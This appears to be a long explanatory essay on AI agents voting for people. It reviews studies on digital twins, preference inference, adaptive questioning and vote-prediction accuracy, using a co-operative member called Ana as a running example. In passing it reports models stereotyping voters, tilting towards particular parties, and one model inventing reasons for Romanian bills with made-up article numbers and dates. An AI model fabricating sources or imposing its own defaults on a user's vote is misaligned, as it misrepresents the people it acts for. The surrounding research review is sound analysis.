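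In a study by Yun and colleagues, the model's predictions of how much participants valued forming their own ideas came within a point of their answers 74.6 percent of the time, one of its better results. Yet it scored only 0.01 on a measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Probably nearly everyone in the study rated independent thinking highly, so the model could come close without identifying who valued it more.

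Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. A *digital twin* is a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. The researchers used the posts of 125 Facebook users who had also taken a personality test. Four language models read each user's posts and filled in a 60-item questionnaire as that user. The answers gave scores from 1 to 5 on five broad traits, such as openness to new ideas and extraversion. The researchers then had the models fill in the questionnaire without any posts, to see what they would answer by default.

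The posts often made little difference to accuracy. On openness, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 points on average with the posts and 0.58 without them. Gemma, a much smaller model, was off by 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without. Both did better than the study's main baseline, which picked a score at random from those of a large population and was off by 0.68. But random picks are easier to beat than a constant guess. For the ten co-operative members, picking one of their ten scores at random for each person would give an average error of 0.64, while always guessing 4 would give 0.4.

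GPT-4 was also much more accurate for some users than for others. Its error on openness was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most users in the sample scored high on this trait, so a model that leans towards high scores will do well on average but badly for the people who differ most from the rest.

The posts did help in some cases. When Llama, another small model, answered the whole questionnaire at once, reading the posts cut its error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68. That is only slightly better than the random baseline's 0.75, and much of the gain may have come from moving the model away from a very poor default. When the researchers gave the models longer stretches of a user's posts, the error sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes stayed the same.

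In another test, Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models each user's true personality scores, without any posts, and asked them to produce matching answers. GPT-4 did this convincingly for extraversion and neuroticism and less clearly for the other traits, while the smaller models often struggled with people who scored unusually high or low. An agent can therefore have an accurate profile of Ana and still predict her answers badly.

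Inferring personality is different from predicting a vote on heat pumps, and the study used GPT-4 and three small open models. Di Cursi and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may do better. Any voting agent, however good its model, should still be compared with a model that has read nothing about the user. If Ana's agent can't predict her vote better with her records than without them, there is little reason to let it read them.

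### Preferences that users leave unstated

People rarely state their preferences in a form that an agent can copy into a profile. Researchers have therefore tested whether models can infer what a simulated user wants from hints dropped over a long series of chats. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) simulated 1,000 users and found that the leading models of the time still did poorly at this. Better reasoning helped more than the ability to handle long texts, and a small model trained for the task beat GPT-5. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) spreads the user's data over several platforms and also tests whether agents leave out personal information when they should. The strongest agents solve only slightly more than half of its tasks.

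A preference can also change without the user saying so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates 360 users with six months of chats each. In one example, a woman enjoys open-ended philosophical discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model then has to choose among five replies, including one that suits her new preference and one that suits her old one.

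The best of 25 models got 52.8 percent of the questions right. Random guessing would get 20 percent, and ten models scored below that. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the chats. Still, when they made mistakes, all 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly.

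A further test asked two newer models 200 questions about changed preferences. Gemini 4 Argon got 63.5 percent right and GPT-6 Astra 28.5 percent. Removing the irrelevant chats didn't help either model, so finding the evidence in a long history wasn't the main problem. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, Gemini's score rose by 11 points and Astra's by 22. Both models were better at using a stated change than at inferring it from evidence such as a new job.

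The same two models scored lower when they took notes on the relevant chats and answered from the notes alone, even though the researchers had told them to record any changed preferences. Gemini's score fell from 58.0 to 42.0 percent, and Astra's from 27.0 to 21.5 percent. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5 percent of the questions, while picking passages at random would have found it for 22.1 percent. A conversation about a new job may not contain any of the words in a later question about advice, just as Ana's message about Mrs Costa's bedroom doesn't mention heat pumps.

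The inference is harder with real people, because most events don't change what they want. As part of the same project, 160 volunteers rated six related preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5 percent of the events came with a large shift, in which two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An agent that rewrote its profile after every event in Ana's life would make many needless changes. *HorizonBench* is also mostly about how people like an assistant to talk to them, so models might do better or worse on a question about a building's finances.

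### Silence, strength and trade-offs

Chat logs are good evidence of what people talk about and how they talk. Participants in *AI and My Values* recognised their own expressions in the model's answers, and one was struck that an answer reflected her fear of heights. Chat logs can also reveal things that people leave out of a survey. One man said his chats showed his wish to be rich, although he had been telling himself he did not want that.

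Views that never come up are much harder to infer. One participant rated care for nature 6 out of 6, but the model gave him a 2, even though he had talked about meditation and expected the model to connect the two. As with the man who never mentioned national security, the model scored silence as a lack of interest. Under the observation model from the previous section, silence is evidence only if people who care about a subject would usually mention it in that setting, and few people bring up national security when telling a friend about dinner. The model's agreement with participants on the security of society was close to chance, at 0.08, which is a poor sign for an agent that votes on public questions using private small talk.

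It is also difficult to infer how strongly a person holds a value, and in two cases the model drew a strong conclusion from a small detail. One participant liked to tease Day to see how it would react. The model concluded that he wanted power over others and rated this value 5 out of 6, while he had rated it 2. Another participant had rated being wealthy at 5, but the model rated it 2 for him, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab.

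A vote often depends on a trade-off, but people seldom write down how much of one thing they would give up for another. Suppose Ana believes that a heat pump costs €6,000, saves €200 a year and lasts fifteen years. She expects to get back €3,000, so she would be paying the other €3,000 for lower emissions and whatever else she likes about the plan. If she has written "we should do more for the climate", that shows she cares, but someone willing to pay €500 for those benefits might write the same sentence as someone willing to pay €5,000. If both would write it equally often, the agent can't use it to tell which of the two amounts Ana would pay.

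The agent would learn more from a record of a choice with a price attached. If Ana's chats show that she pays an extra €15 a month for green electricity, that comes to €2,700 over fifteen years, though it may not buy the same cut in emissions. The €2,700 is a minimum, since she might have been willing to pay more. It is too close to €3,000 for the agent to be sure of her vote.

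## What direct statements and interviews add

Ana's chats showed that she would pay at least €2,700 over fifteen years for lower emissions, but her agent needed to know whether she would pay €3,000. The agent could find out by asking whether she would pay €200 a year for fifteen years to live in a building that burns no gas, whereas years of further chats might never settle it.

Ana's chats cover only what she happened to write about, but her agent can ask her about what they leave out. If she has never mentioned the noise of heat pumps, the agent can ask whether it would bother her. The agent also knows which options she was choosing from, because it wrote the question.

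### Choosing the next question

Every question uses up some of the attention that the agent is supposed to save, so it should ask the ones that help most. Suppose it has no idea how Ana would vote and can ask her one of two questions before Friday:

- "Do you care about the climate?" Assume that 90 percent of the plan's supporters would say yes, but so would 80 percent of its opponents.
- "Do you expect a heat pump to save you at least €600 a year?" Assume that 80 percent of supporters would say yes, and only 20 percent of opponents.

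A yes to the climate question raises the chance that Ana supports the plan from 50 to 53 percent, and a no lowers it to 33 percent. If the agent then votes for the more likely option, it will be right 55 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. An answer to the savings question moves the chance to either 80 or 20 percent, so the agent will be right 80 percent of the time.

Researchers usually measure uncertainty in bits. An even chance between two options is one bit of uncertainty, and certainty is zero. A question's *expected information gain* is the average amount of uncertainty its answer removes, which is 0.01 bits for the climate question and 0.28 bits for the savings question. In adaptive questioning, the agent estimates this gain for every question it could ask, asks the one with the highest estimated gain, uses the answer to update its estimate of the user's preferences,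 and repeats.

A question is useful only if the answer helps the agent vote. Asking Ana whether she'd like a white pump or a grey one wouldn't help, even if the agent can't predict her answer. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) distinguishes between asking about whatever is most uncertain and asking what reveals most about a person's other preferences. *GUIDE* (2026) calculates how each possible answer would change its estimate, then picks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about how the person ranks the options.

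By this standard, the best question for Friday is "How would you vote?" But the answer settles only one vote, while knowing what Ana would pay for lower emissions also helps with next year's proposal for solar panels. An agent should therefore score its questions against all the votes it expects to cast. *VISTA* (2026) does something similar with surveys, choosing a few questions for what they should reveal about a whole set of other answers. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the best question was expected to reveal at the start, so some people get more questions than others.

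Ana may also ignore a question. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026), which is about groups rather than individuals, accounts for how likely people are to answer. If Ana answers 30 percent of long questions and 90 percent of short ones, a long question that gives the agent 0.40 bits when answered gives it 0.12 bits on average, while a short one that gives it 0.28 bits when answered gives it 0.25 on average.

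### Two hours with an AI interviewer

Interviewers do something similar without calculation when they follow up on incomplete answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tested how well a language model can answer for someone after reading a long interview with them. The latest version of the paper, which has a new title, repeats the tests with Claude Opus 5.5 and removes some questions that were too easy.

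The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, using quotas for age, race, education, party and other traits so that the group roughly resembled the country. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. It had 99 scripted questions, starting with the person's life story, and added about 82 follow-up questions of its own. For example, it might ask about favourite trails if someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, but it could move on if someone said they were a dentist.

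Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The language model used each person's interview transcript to predict their first set of answers.

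The table shows how often the model picked a person's exact answer on 150 GSS questions when given different information about that person. Participants repeated their own answers two weeks later 79.5 percent of the time, and the last column compares the newer model's accuracy with that rate.

| What the model knew | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
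| Five demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% | 77% |
| A short self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% | 76% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 64.9% | 69.3% | 88% |
| The interview | 65.6% | 69.4% | 88% |
| The interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% | 92% |

With either model, the interview added about nine points over demographics alone. The newer model scored about four points higher than the older one with or without the interview, so it was better at the task in general but did not benefit more from the interview.

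An agent wouldn't need the full two-hour interview. When the researchers deleted 80 percent of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Reducing the transcripts to bullet points lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Notes hurt performance much more in the tests of changed preferences described in the previous section, where the model had to infer something the user had never said.

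The interview script came from an earlier sociology project and covered people's lives much better than their politics. The transcript stated or implied the person's answer 70 percent of the time for questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26 percent of the time for questions about political attitudes and votes. It stated the political answers outright only 2 percent of the time. A designer who wanted to predict votes could write a more relevant script. For example, Ana's agent would learn more by asking about the building's finances for ten minutes than by asking about her childhood for an hour.

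### What the 85 percent means

The study's best-known figure is that the simulations were 85 percent accurate on the GSS. This is a *normalised accuracy*, the model's accuracy divided by the person's *self-consistency*, or how often they give the same answer when asked again later. In the original version, the model matched 68.85 percent of participants' answers and participants matched 81.25 percent of their own, which gives a ratio of 0.85.

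If people are 80 percent consistent, a normalised accuracy of 85 percent means that the model gives the person's answer 68 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). On a subject where people are only 60 percent consistent, the same normalised accuracy means 51 percent agreement, which is about what random guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no vote.

Dividing a model's accuracy by people's self-consistency is a reasonable way to judge the model, since nobody can expect it to predict answers that people don't repeat themselves. But Ana has one vote on Friday, and she cares how often the agent would cast it as she would. The latest version of the paper reports raw accuracy first, for clarity.

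In the original version, a model that knew only a few demographic facts scored 71 percent on the same measure, so most of the 85 percent didn't depend on the interview. The interview's value is better measured by the nine or so points it adds to raw accuracy. That is a real gain, though three of Park's team, including Park, have since co-founded a company that sells simulations of this kind.

### Twins that barely resemble the person

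Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used a panel of Americans who had each answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic choices and background, and gave these answers to GPT-4.1 to create a digital twin of each person. They then ran 19 new preregistered studies on 1,784 panel members and their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

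The researchers scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range, so an answer one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins who gave higher answers, with 1 for a perfect relationship and 0 for none.

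| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers hardly improved accuracy over using no personal data, and were not significantly better than demographics. They improved correlation more, but 0.20 is still low. If the co-operative's members were evenly split on a vote and their agents also cast half their votes each way, a correlation of 0.20 between the agents' votes and the members' own would mean the agents were right 60 percent of the time.

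Changing the model made little difference. The best version reached a correlation of 0.23, and neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro beat it. The data are part of the difficulty. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional prediction program on up to 650 participants' real answers to each new question, which the twins were not given. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it also had the 500 earlier answers.

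Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins distort people:

- They are too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.
- They rely on stereotypes. Their answers were closer still to those of a model that knew only the person's demographics.
- They represent some groups better than others, with higher accuracy for people who were richer, more educated or politically moderate.
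- They have ideological leanings. Compared with the real people, they were readier to accept hiring by algorithm and to pay taxes for better healthcare.
- They are too rational and know too much, often getting factual questions right that their human counterparts got wrong.

The ideological leanings are especially worrying in voting because they push many agents in the same direction, so they don't cancel out across an electorate. An agent that knows more than its user can also become a trustee instead of a delegate, as would happen if Ana's twin can't avoid using the engineers' figure for the savings instead of hers.

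### How both results can hold

The two studies use different measures. Park and colleagues compare each person's answers with the model's across many questions, while each correlation that Peng and colleagues report compares many people on a single question.

Suppose Ana and a neighbour rate proposals to repair the fire doors, buy heat pumps and raise the monthly fee on a scale from 1 to 5. Ana gives them 5, 4 and 1, and the neighbour gives them 5, 2 and 2. A model with no information about either of them predicts 5, 3 and 1 for both. Its predictions correlate at 0.96 with Ana's ratings and 0.87 with the neighbour's, because most people want working fire doors and few want higher fees. Yet the model predicts the same rating for both on heat pumps, where they differ most.

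Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, show that this happens in practice. They tested six models on 17 tasks, using data from the same panel as Peng and colleagues. Correlations across people on a single question were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across a single person's answers were medium to large. Both results come from the same people, models and answers, so the choice of measure alone can make a twin look good or bad.

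The studies also differ in how closely the new questions relate to the information the model was given. A GSS question about spending on education is fairly close to a two-hour conversation about someone's life and politics. Many of the questions in the 19 new studies were largely unrelated to the 500 earlier ones. When Zhang and Ma varied the information a model had about a person before it filled in a personality test, a small set of closely related answers worked nearly as well as all the information they had.

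Related answers can raise even the stricter kind of correlation. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), Garzón, Baron and colleagues gave a small language model about 175 answers from each of several thousand Europeans over 50, and held back the answer it had to predict. For whether people expected to be working full-time after 63, the correlation across people was 0.28, compared with 0.08 when the model had only their demographics. The 175 answers included some about work, which probably helped.

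Park's participants also played games for money, which were further from what the interviews covered. They had to decide, for example, how much of $5 to share with a stranger. The interviews didn't help the model predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.28, the same as if it had predicted the average choice for everyone. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. Even a two-hour conversation about fairness may not reveal how someone will share money. A vote on whether to spend €6,000 per flat may resemble these games in some ways.

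The last part of the explanation is that a model can match a person by giving the answer most people give. Park and colleagues checked for this on the GSS. With only demographics, the model's answers matched the real person's on 61 percent of questions and those of a model given no personal information on 75 percent. With the interview and survey answers, they matched the person's on 73 percent and the uninformed model's on 64 percent. So on these questions, a recent model with relevant information captures something specific to the person. The same information roughly halved most of the other distortions they measured, but it didn't make the model any less rational in the games.

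Direct statements should therefore help Ana's agent on proposals close to what it has asked her about. On distant subjects, the agent may do little better than a guess from her age and politics. These studies tested survey answers and small experiments rather than ballots, whereas in a Stanford class, interviews informed real votes.

### Answers that depend on the asking

Even when asked directly, people may answer the same question differently later. Park's participants changed about one GSS answer in five within two weeks, which is too soon for many people to have changed their minds about society. Some probably misread a question or clicked carelessly, and others may never have had a firm opinion.

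These explanations have different consequences for an agent. In a hypothetical co-operative, 60 percent of members have a firm view on a yes-or-no question and 40 percent answer at random. Half of the random answers will be the same next time, so 80 percent of members will give the same answer twice. In another co-operative, every member leans one way and gives that answer 89 percent of the time. About 80 percent of these members will also repeat their answer, counting both those who give their usual answer twice and those who give the unusual one twice.

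An ideal agent would always give each member's usual answer, and so would match 80 percent of the answers in the first co-operative and 89 percent in the second. An agent's accuracy can therefore exceed members' self-consistency, in which case its normalised accuracy is above 100 percent. In the first co-operative, two members in five have no preference for an agent to find, and it could identify them only by asking the same people several times.

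Wording matters too, even when people answer frankly. In an American experiment from 1941, many more people said the government should not allow speeches against democracy than said it should forbid them. Ana might say yes to "Should we replace our old gas boilers?" and no to "Should we spend €480,000 of our reserves?", though both describe Friday's proposal. Pollsters have the same problem, but the agent both chooses the wording and casts the vote. It could ask an important question in two ways and treat the preference as uncertain if the answers conflict.

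Ana will be asked some questions she has never considered. People often answer such questions anyway, and pollsters have collected opinions on laws that don't exist. Suppose half the members have never thought about what a heat pump saves and answer the €600 question at random. Then 65 percent of supporters will say yes instead of 80 percent, and 35 percent of opponents will say yes instead of 20 percent. If Ana says yes, the chance that she supports the plan is now 65 percent, but an agent that doesn't allow for guessing will still estimate it at 80 percent.

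Offering "I haven't thought about it" as an answer would help if the agent can predict when a user would give it. The models in the retirement study weren't good at this. When Garzón and colleagues asked how much financial risk people would take with their savings, some real respondents said they didn't know or refused to answer, but the agents with 175 answers to draw on never did.

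## How accurately agents cast votes for people

Ana's agent can get Friday's vote wrong in two ways. It can misjudge what she wants, for example by concluding from her complaints about the gas bill that she would welcome any replacement for gas. It can also understand what she wants but misapply that knowledge to the proposal. Suppose it correctly infers that she wants her older neighbours to be able to afford to stay. If it thinks each household must pay the €6,000 per flat, when the money is already in the reserves, it may vote no when Ana would vote yes.

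An agent's voting accuracy reflects two kinds of error, misjudging the person and misapplying the person's profile to a proposal. If an agent judges people correctly 80 percent of the time and applies a profile correctly 90 percent of the time, it will be right on 74 percent of yes-or-no votes. It gets both steps right 72 percent of the time, and another 2 percent of the time it gets both wrong and the errors cancel. Longer interviews could raise the 80 percent, but they won't stop an agent from misreading proposals.

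### Applying a correct profile

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested the second step almost by itself. They used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Respondents had placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on three issues: taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth. They had also rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these numbers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and asked which party each person should vote for. Gemini did not have to infer the voters' views, so any poor advice had to come from how it matched those views to parties.

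Atkinson and Saproza compared the advice with a simple formula based on political scientists' ratings of the parties. For each party, the formula multiplies the voter's distance from the party on each issue by that issue's importance and adds up the results. It recommends the party with the lowest total.

Suppose a voter is at 9 on immigration, where higher numbers mean tighter limits, and rates the issue 5 for importance. Party A is at 7 on immigration and has a total of 12 over the three issues. Party B has a total of 22, so the formula recommends A, which has the lower total. A model that is exactly right about the voter but wrongly places Party A at 4 on immigration raises A's total by 15 to 27, and so wrongly recommends B.

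Gemini agreed with the formula for 68 percent of the voters, compared with the 14 percent expected from picking at random among the seven parties. Just over half of the voters would have voted for a party closer to their own positions if they had followed Gemini's advice. Just over 12 percent would have voted for one further away, and for most of the rest Gemini named the party they had chosen. People with little interest in politics or little formal education would have gained the most. But people also vote on candidates, past performance and dozens of other issues, so someone who chose a party further from their positions on these three issues may have had good reasons.

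When Gemini disagreed with the formula, it favoured some parties over others. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of the voters, while the formula recommended it to about 20 percent and only 15 percent had voted for it. Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2 percent, compared with 5 percent for the formula, and hardly ever recommended the BSW, another small party. Most of the mismatches were between parties on the same side of politics. For example, the extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP.

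When the researchers repeated the whole test, Gemini named the same party for 85 percent of the voters, and the party totals hardly changed. Some individual recommendations were therefore due to chance, but the tilt towards the AfD wasn't. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini's training data may have included more about the AfD than about smaller parties, or that Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which is the kind of mistake that moved our voter from A to B. The prompt also asked how people *should* vote, so Gemini could have acted as a trustee.

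German parties are well documented, but a model's training data probably contains nothing about Ana's co-operative, so the model has to infer the board's aims from the proposal alone. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested a similar task by having six models read 15 changes to Romanian law and infer the justification the sponsors had given for each. A language model scored their versions against the official ones, and the best three models averaged over 4.6 out of 5. All six did well on routine bills, such as those that put an EU directive into national law, but invented plausible reasons for bills with an unusual political background. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the top three, often gave the right kinds of argument but supported them with made-up article numbers or wrong dates.

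### Ten votes in a Stanford class

*Training AI to Govern for Us*, a post on Andy Hall's newsletter Free Systems, describes how his class at Stanford's business school tested both steps together. The thirty students first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would later serve as a test. In class, each student then talked to an agent about how they vote. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the student's saved answers in full before every vote.

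On average, the agents matched 62 percent of their students' votes. Two agents matched all ten.

Hall had expected the students mostly to give yes-or-no answers, but several invented their own ways of teaching an agent:

- One student noticed after about twenty questions that her agent kept returning to environmental and diversity issues, which she had already covered. She asked for ten quick questions that it expected her to find hard, and it turned to gun control and healthcare. This agent got a perfect score.
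- Another answered only a few questions, then had the agent interview him about his values and told it to argue against his answers. His agent also got a perfect score.
- A third gave five long answers that set out his rules, the exceptions and the subjects to which each rule did not apply.
- A fourth asked the agent what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on subjects they had not discussed. It replied with a principle he had never stated but recognised as his own, that he wanted companies to be transparent but not restricted.
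- A fifth had Claude read the newsletters she follows and write a "constitution" of her values from them.

Two agents scored ten out of ten, and Hall and his colleagues think this points to a good way of training. They calculate that agents flipping coins would produce two perfect scores about once in 4,600 tries. But a coin is the wrong comparison, because the agents were right 62 percent of the time on average. An agent with that accuracy has a 0.8 percent chance (0.62^10) of a perfect score, and at least two of thirty such agents would get one about 3 percent of the time.

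That is still unlikely enough to suggest that some agents were better than others, but some students may just be easier to predict. Suppose agents are right 75 percent of the time for half of the class and 49 percent for the other half. The average is still 62 percent, but the chance of two or more perfect scores rises to about one in five, even if everyone uses the same style. The two successful students also took nearly opposite approaches, one covering many subjects and the other few, so their scores are weak evidence for either style. A better test would assign the styles to students at random and use far more than ten votes.

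The 62 percent average should also be compared with the score from casting the majority's vote for everyone, not just with the 50 percent expected from coin flips. Like the agents in the earlier example that always vote no, this method can score well without any interviews. If the class split 62 to 38 on the average proposal, it would match the agents' score. *Training AI to Govern for Us* doesn't report the splits, so the students' interviews may have improved accuracy a good deal or not at all.

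A week later, the agents voted in a simulated legislature on the three most divisive proposals, and they could also trade votes for tokens. One student's agent voted against her on all three, and she could not find out why. This may have been chance. An agent that is wrong 38 percent of the time will get all three votes wrong about 5 percent of the time, so a class of thirty should expect one or two such cases.

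### Predicting votes from a few facts

In 2018, Hidalgo proposed *augmented democracy*, in which software would predict how each citizen would vote on each bill. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), tests this idea in a study that first appeared in 2024 with Hidalgo as a co-author. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers visited a website that repeatedly showed them two policy proposals and asked which they preferred. They made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from a set of 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro.

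The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the other half's choices. For each person in the second half, the models received only a few facts, such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The best model, Llama 2, predicted 77 percent of the choices correctly. GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon scored between 69 and 70 percent. All of these models are now several generations old.

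The main baseline was a "bundle rule", which predicts that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted 65 to 77 percent of choices between two proposals by the same candidate, which the rule cannot predict. The models therefore learned more than party loyalty, but some of what they learned may just be which proposals are popular.

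The thesis also reports how well the models help to estimate what the whole group wants. The measure is each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. The choices of a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for only about 30 percent of the variation in the full group's win rates. When a model added predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers, the figure rose to about 75 percent. When the sample was a random quarter of the volunteers, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points, because the real choices already gave a fairly good estimate.

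Win rates rank the proposals but don't measure whether people support them, which agents need to know to cast yes-or-no votes. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so if each proposal appears equally often, the win rates average 50 percent whatever people think. Agents could correctly infer that Ana's neighbours prefer heat pumps to solar panels, and then vote yes to both when most of the neighbours would reject both.

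Presidential elections seem to be easier to predict. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave two models short profiles of Americans who had reported in a survey how they voted. The profiles contained race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the right candidate for 85 percent of the 5,141 voters in the 2020 sample, and Llama 3.1, a small open model, did so for 86 percent.

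| Test | What the model knew | The choice | Agreement | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson and Saproza | The voter's views on three issues | Seven parties | 68%, with a formula | 14% |
| Free Systems | An interview | Yes or no to a shareholder proposal | 62%, with the person | 50% |
| Gudiño-Rosero | Demographics and political orientation | One of two policies | 69–77% (four models), with the person | 50% |
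| Qi and colleagues | Demographics and ideology | One of two presidential candidates | 85–86%, with the person | 50% |

The agents with the most personal information had the lowest score, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that interviews are useless. A conservative American will usually vote Republican, but knowing that she is conservative does little to predict how she would vote on an audit committee. Ana's vote on heat pumps is probably more like the votes on shareholder proposals, so we shouldn't expect 85 percent accuracy from her agent based on the presidential results.

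### What fills the gaps in a thin profile

A profile never covers everything, but a language model will usually answer anyway. Where the profile has a gap, the model's answer depends largely on its *model default*, the position it takes when it has no information about the user. This default is the agent's starting odds in the earlier calculations.

Suppose a model starts with odds of 4 to 1 that any given person would support a green proposal, and each message a person writes against it divides those odds by three. One of Ana's neighbours opposes the heat pumps but has written only one message against them. His odds fall to 4 to 3, so his agent still votes yes. Another opponent has written three such messages on separate occasions. Her odds fall to 4 to 27, so her agent votes no. The model's starting odds lead to the wrong vote for the first neighbour because he has written less.

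Qi and colleagues also tested the models when told only one thing about a voter, such as gender. For each group, Claude picked the same candidate in all 20 repetitions. Since men and women differ only modestly in how they vote, this made the gap between them 18 times its real size. Even with the full profile, Claude's gender gap was about three times the real one in each of three elections. It put the Democratic share 8.5 to 10.6 points too low among men and 3.3 to 8.6 points too high among women. It also overestimated the Republican vote among people with at most a high school education.

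More information doesn't always help. When the researchers removed gender from the 2020 profiles, Claude's largest error for a gender group fell by 42 percent, with no significant loss of accuracy. Removing education reduced its largest error for an education group by 64 percent. But when they removed race, Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from within one point to 18.5 points too low. A designer can't tell in advance whether a fact will lead a model to stereotype or help it predict accurately.

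Adding an instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community didn't solve the problem either. Claude's error for Native Americans roughly doubled, from 12.4 to 25.8 points too Democratic. The sample contained only 89 Native American voters, so the size of the error is uncertain, but the increase was statistically significant.

Defaults also lean politically. Lucau and Voicu summarise earlier studies in which most models gave left-of-centre answers to political questionnaires. In one study, 76 percent of 43 models leaned towards the Democrats in the 2024 presidential race. But the lean depends on the task. Gemini recommended the far right too often in Germany, and Llama's predictions for the American elections of 2012 and 2016 were too Republican overall. An agent that leans left on a questionnaire therefore won't necessarily vote that way for its user. Lucau and Voicu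 consider ignorance of the local context a bigger risk than a fixed ideology.

More than one study found that models predict some groups less accurately than others. In the Brazilian experiment, all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one, even after the researchers balanced the groups in the training data. The American results also show systematic errors for less educated voters. These people may leave less writing for their agents to learn from, in which case the default will decide more of their votes. The people who, according to the German study, gain most from good voting advice may therefore get the least accurate agents.

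### When agents also write the proposals

Agents can also draft the options that people choose between. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users on questions such as how to govern AI. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join a discussion by itself, write an opinion in the user's name, propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and rank everyone's proposals. A statement wins if more agents prefer it than prefer the alternative in every pairwise comparison. If no statement does, a further rule decides the result. Users can change their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and the site recalculates the result.

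By May 2026, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means a computer rates the texts as identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone scored 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic scored 0.649, though there were only 33 of these. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", even though almost all the agents had substantial notes on their users.

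Longer notes didn't make the agents' opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models, were as alike as the rest, with a similarity score of 0.747. The most likely explanation is that the models' defaults were replacing the users' views. The scores don't measure how often the agents were wrong, which would have required users to write and rank for themselves.

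The few corrections users made give some idea of the errors. Several users toned down claims that were too strong, for example changing "essential" to "supporting". The site's instructions may partly explain these overstatements, because they require agents to open with a clear claim and forbid phrases such as "on the other hand". They also require an agent to admit that it has no clear position when its notes give no guidance, which is sensible if the model can recognise when the rule applies.

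The right to correct an agent protects users only if they use it. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own software, only 8 revised one, even though a weekly email pointed out the action most likely to misrepresent them. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, conclude that getting people to come back is at least as hard as representing them. They add that people don't check when the outcome changes nothing, so users might be more careful about a vote on their own building. But Ana has only until Friday to correct her agent, whereas a discussion on Habermolt can stay open indefinitely.

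### From individual errors to the result

How much these errors matter for an election depends on whether they cancel out. Imagine 10,000 voters, of whom 5,200 want yes and 4,800 want no, with an agent voting for each of them. If every agent has an independent 30 percent chance of being wrong, 70 percent of the yes voters' agents and 30 percent of the no voters' agents are expected to vote yes:

5,200 × 0.7 + 4,800 × 0.3 = 5,080

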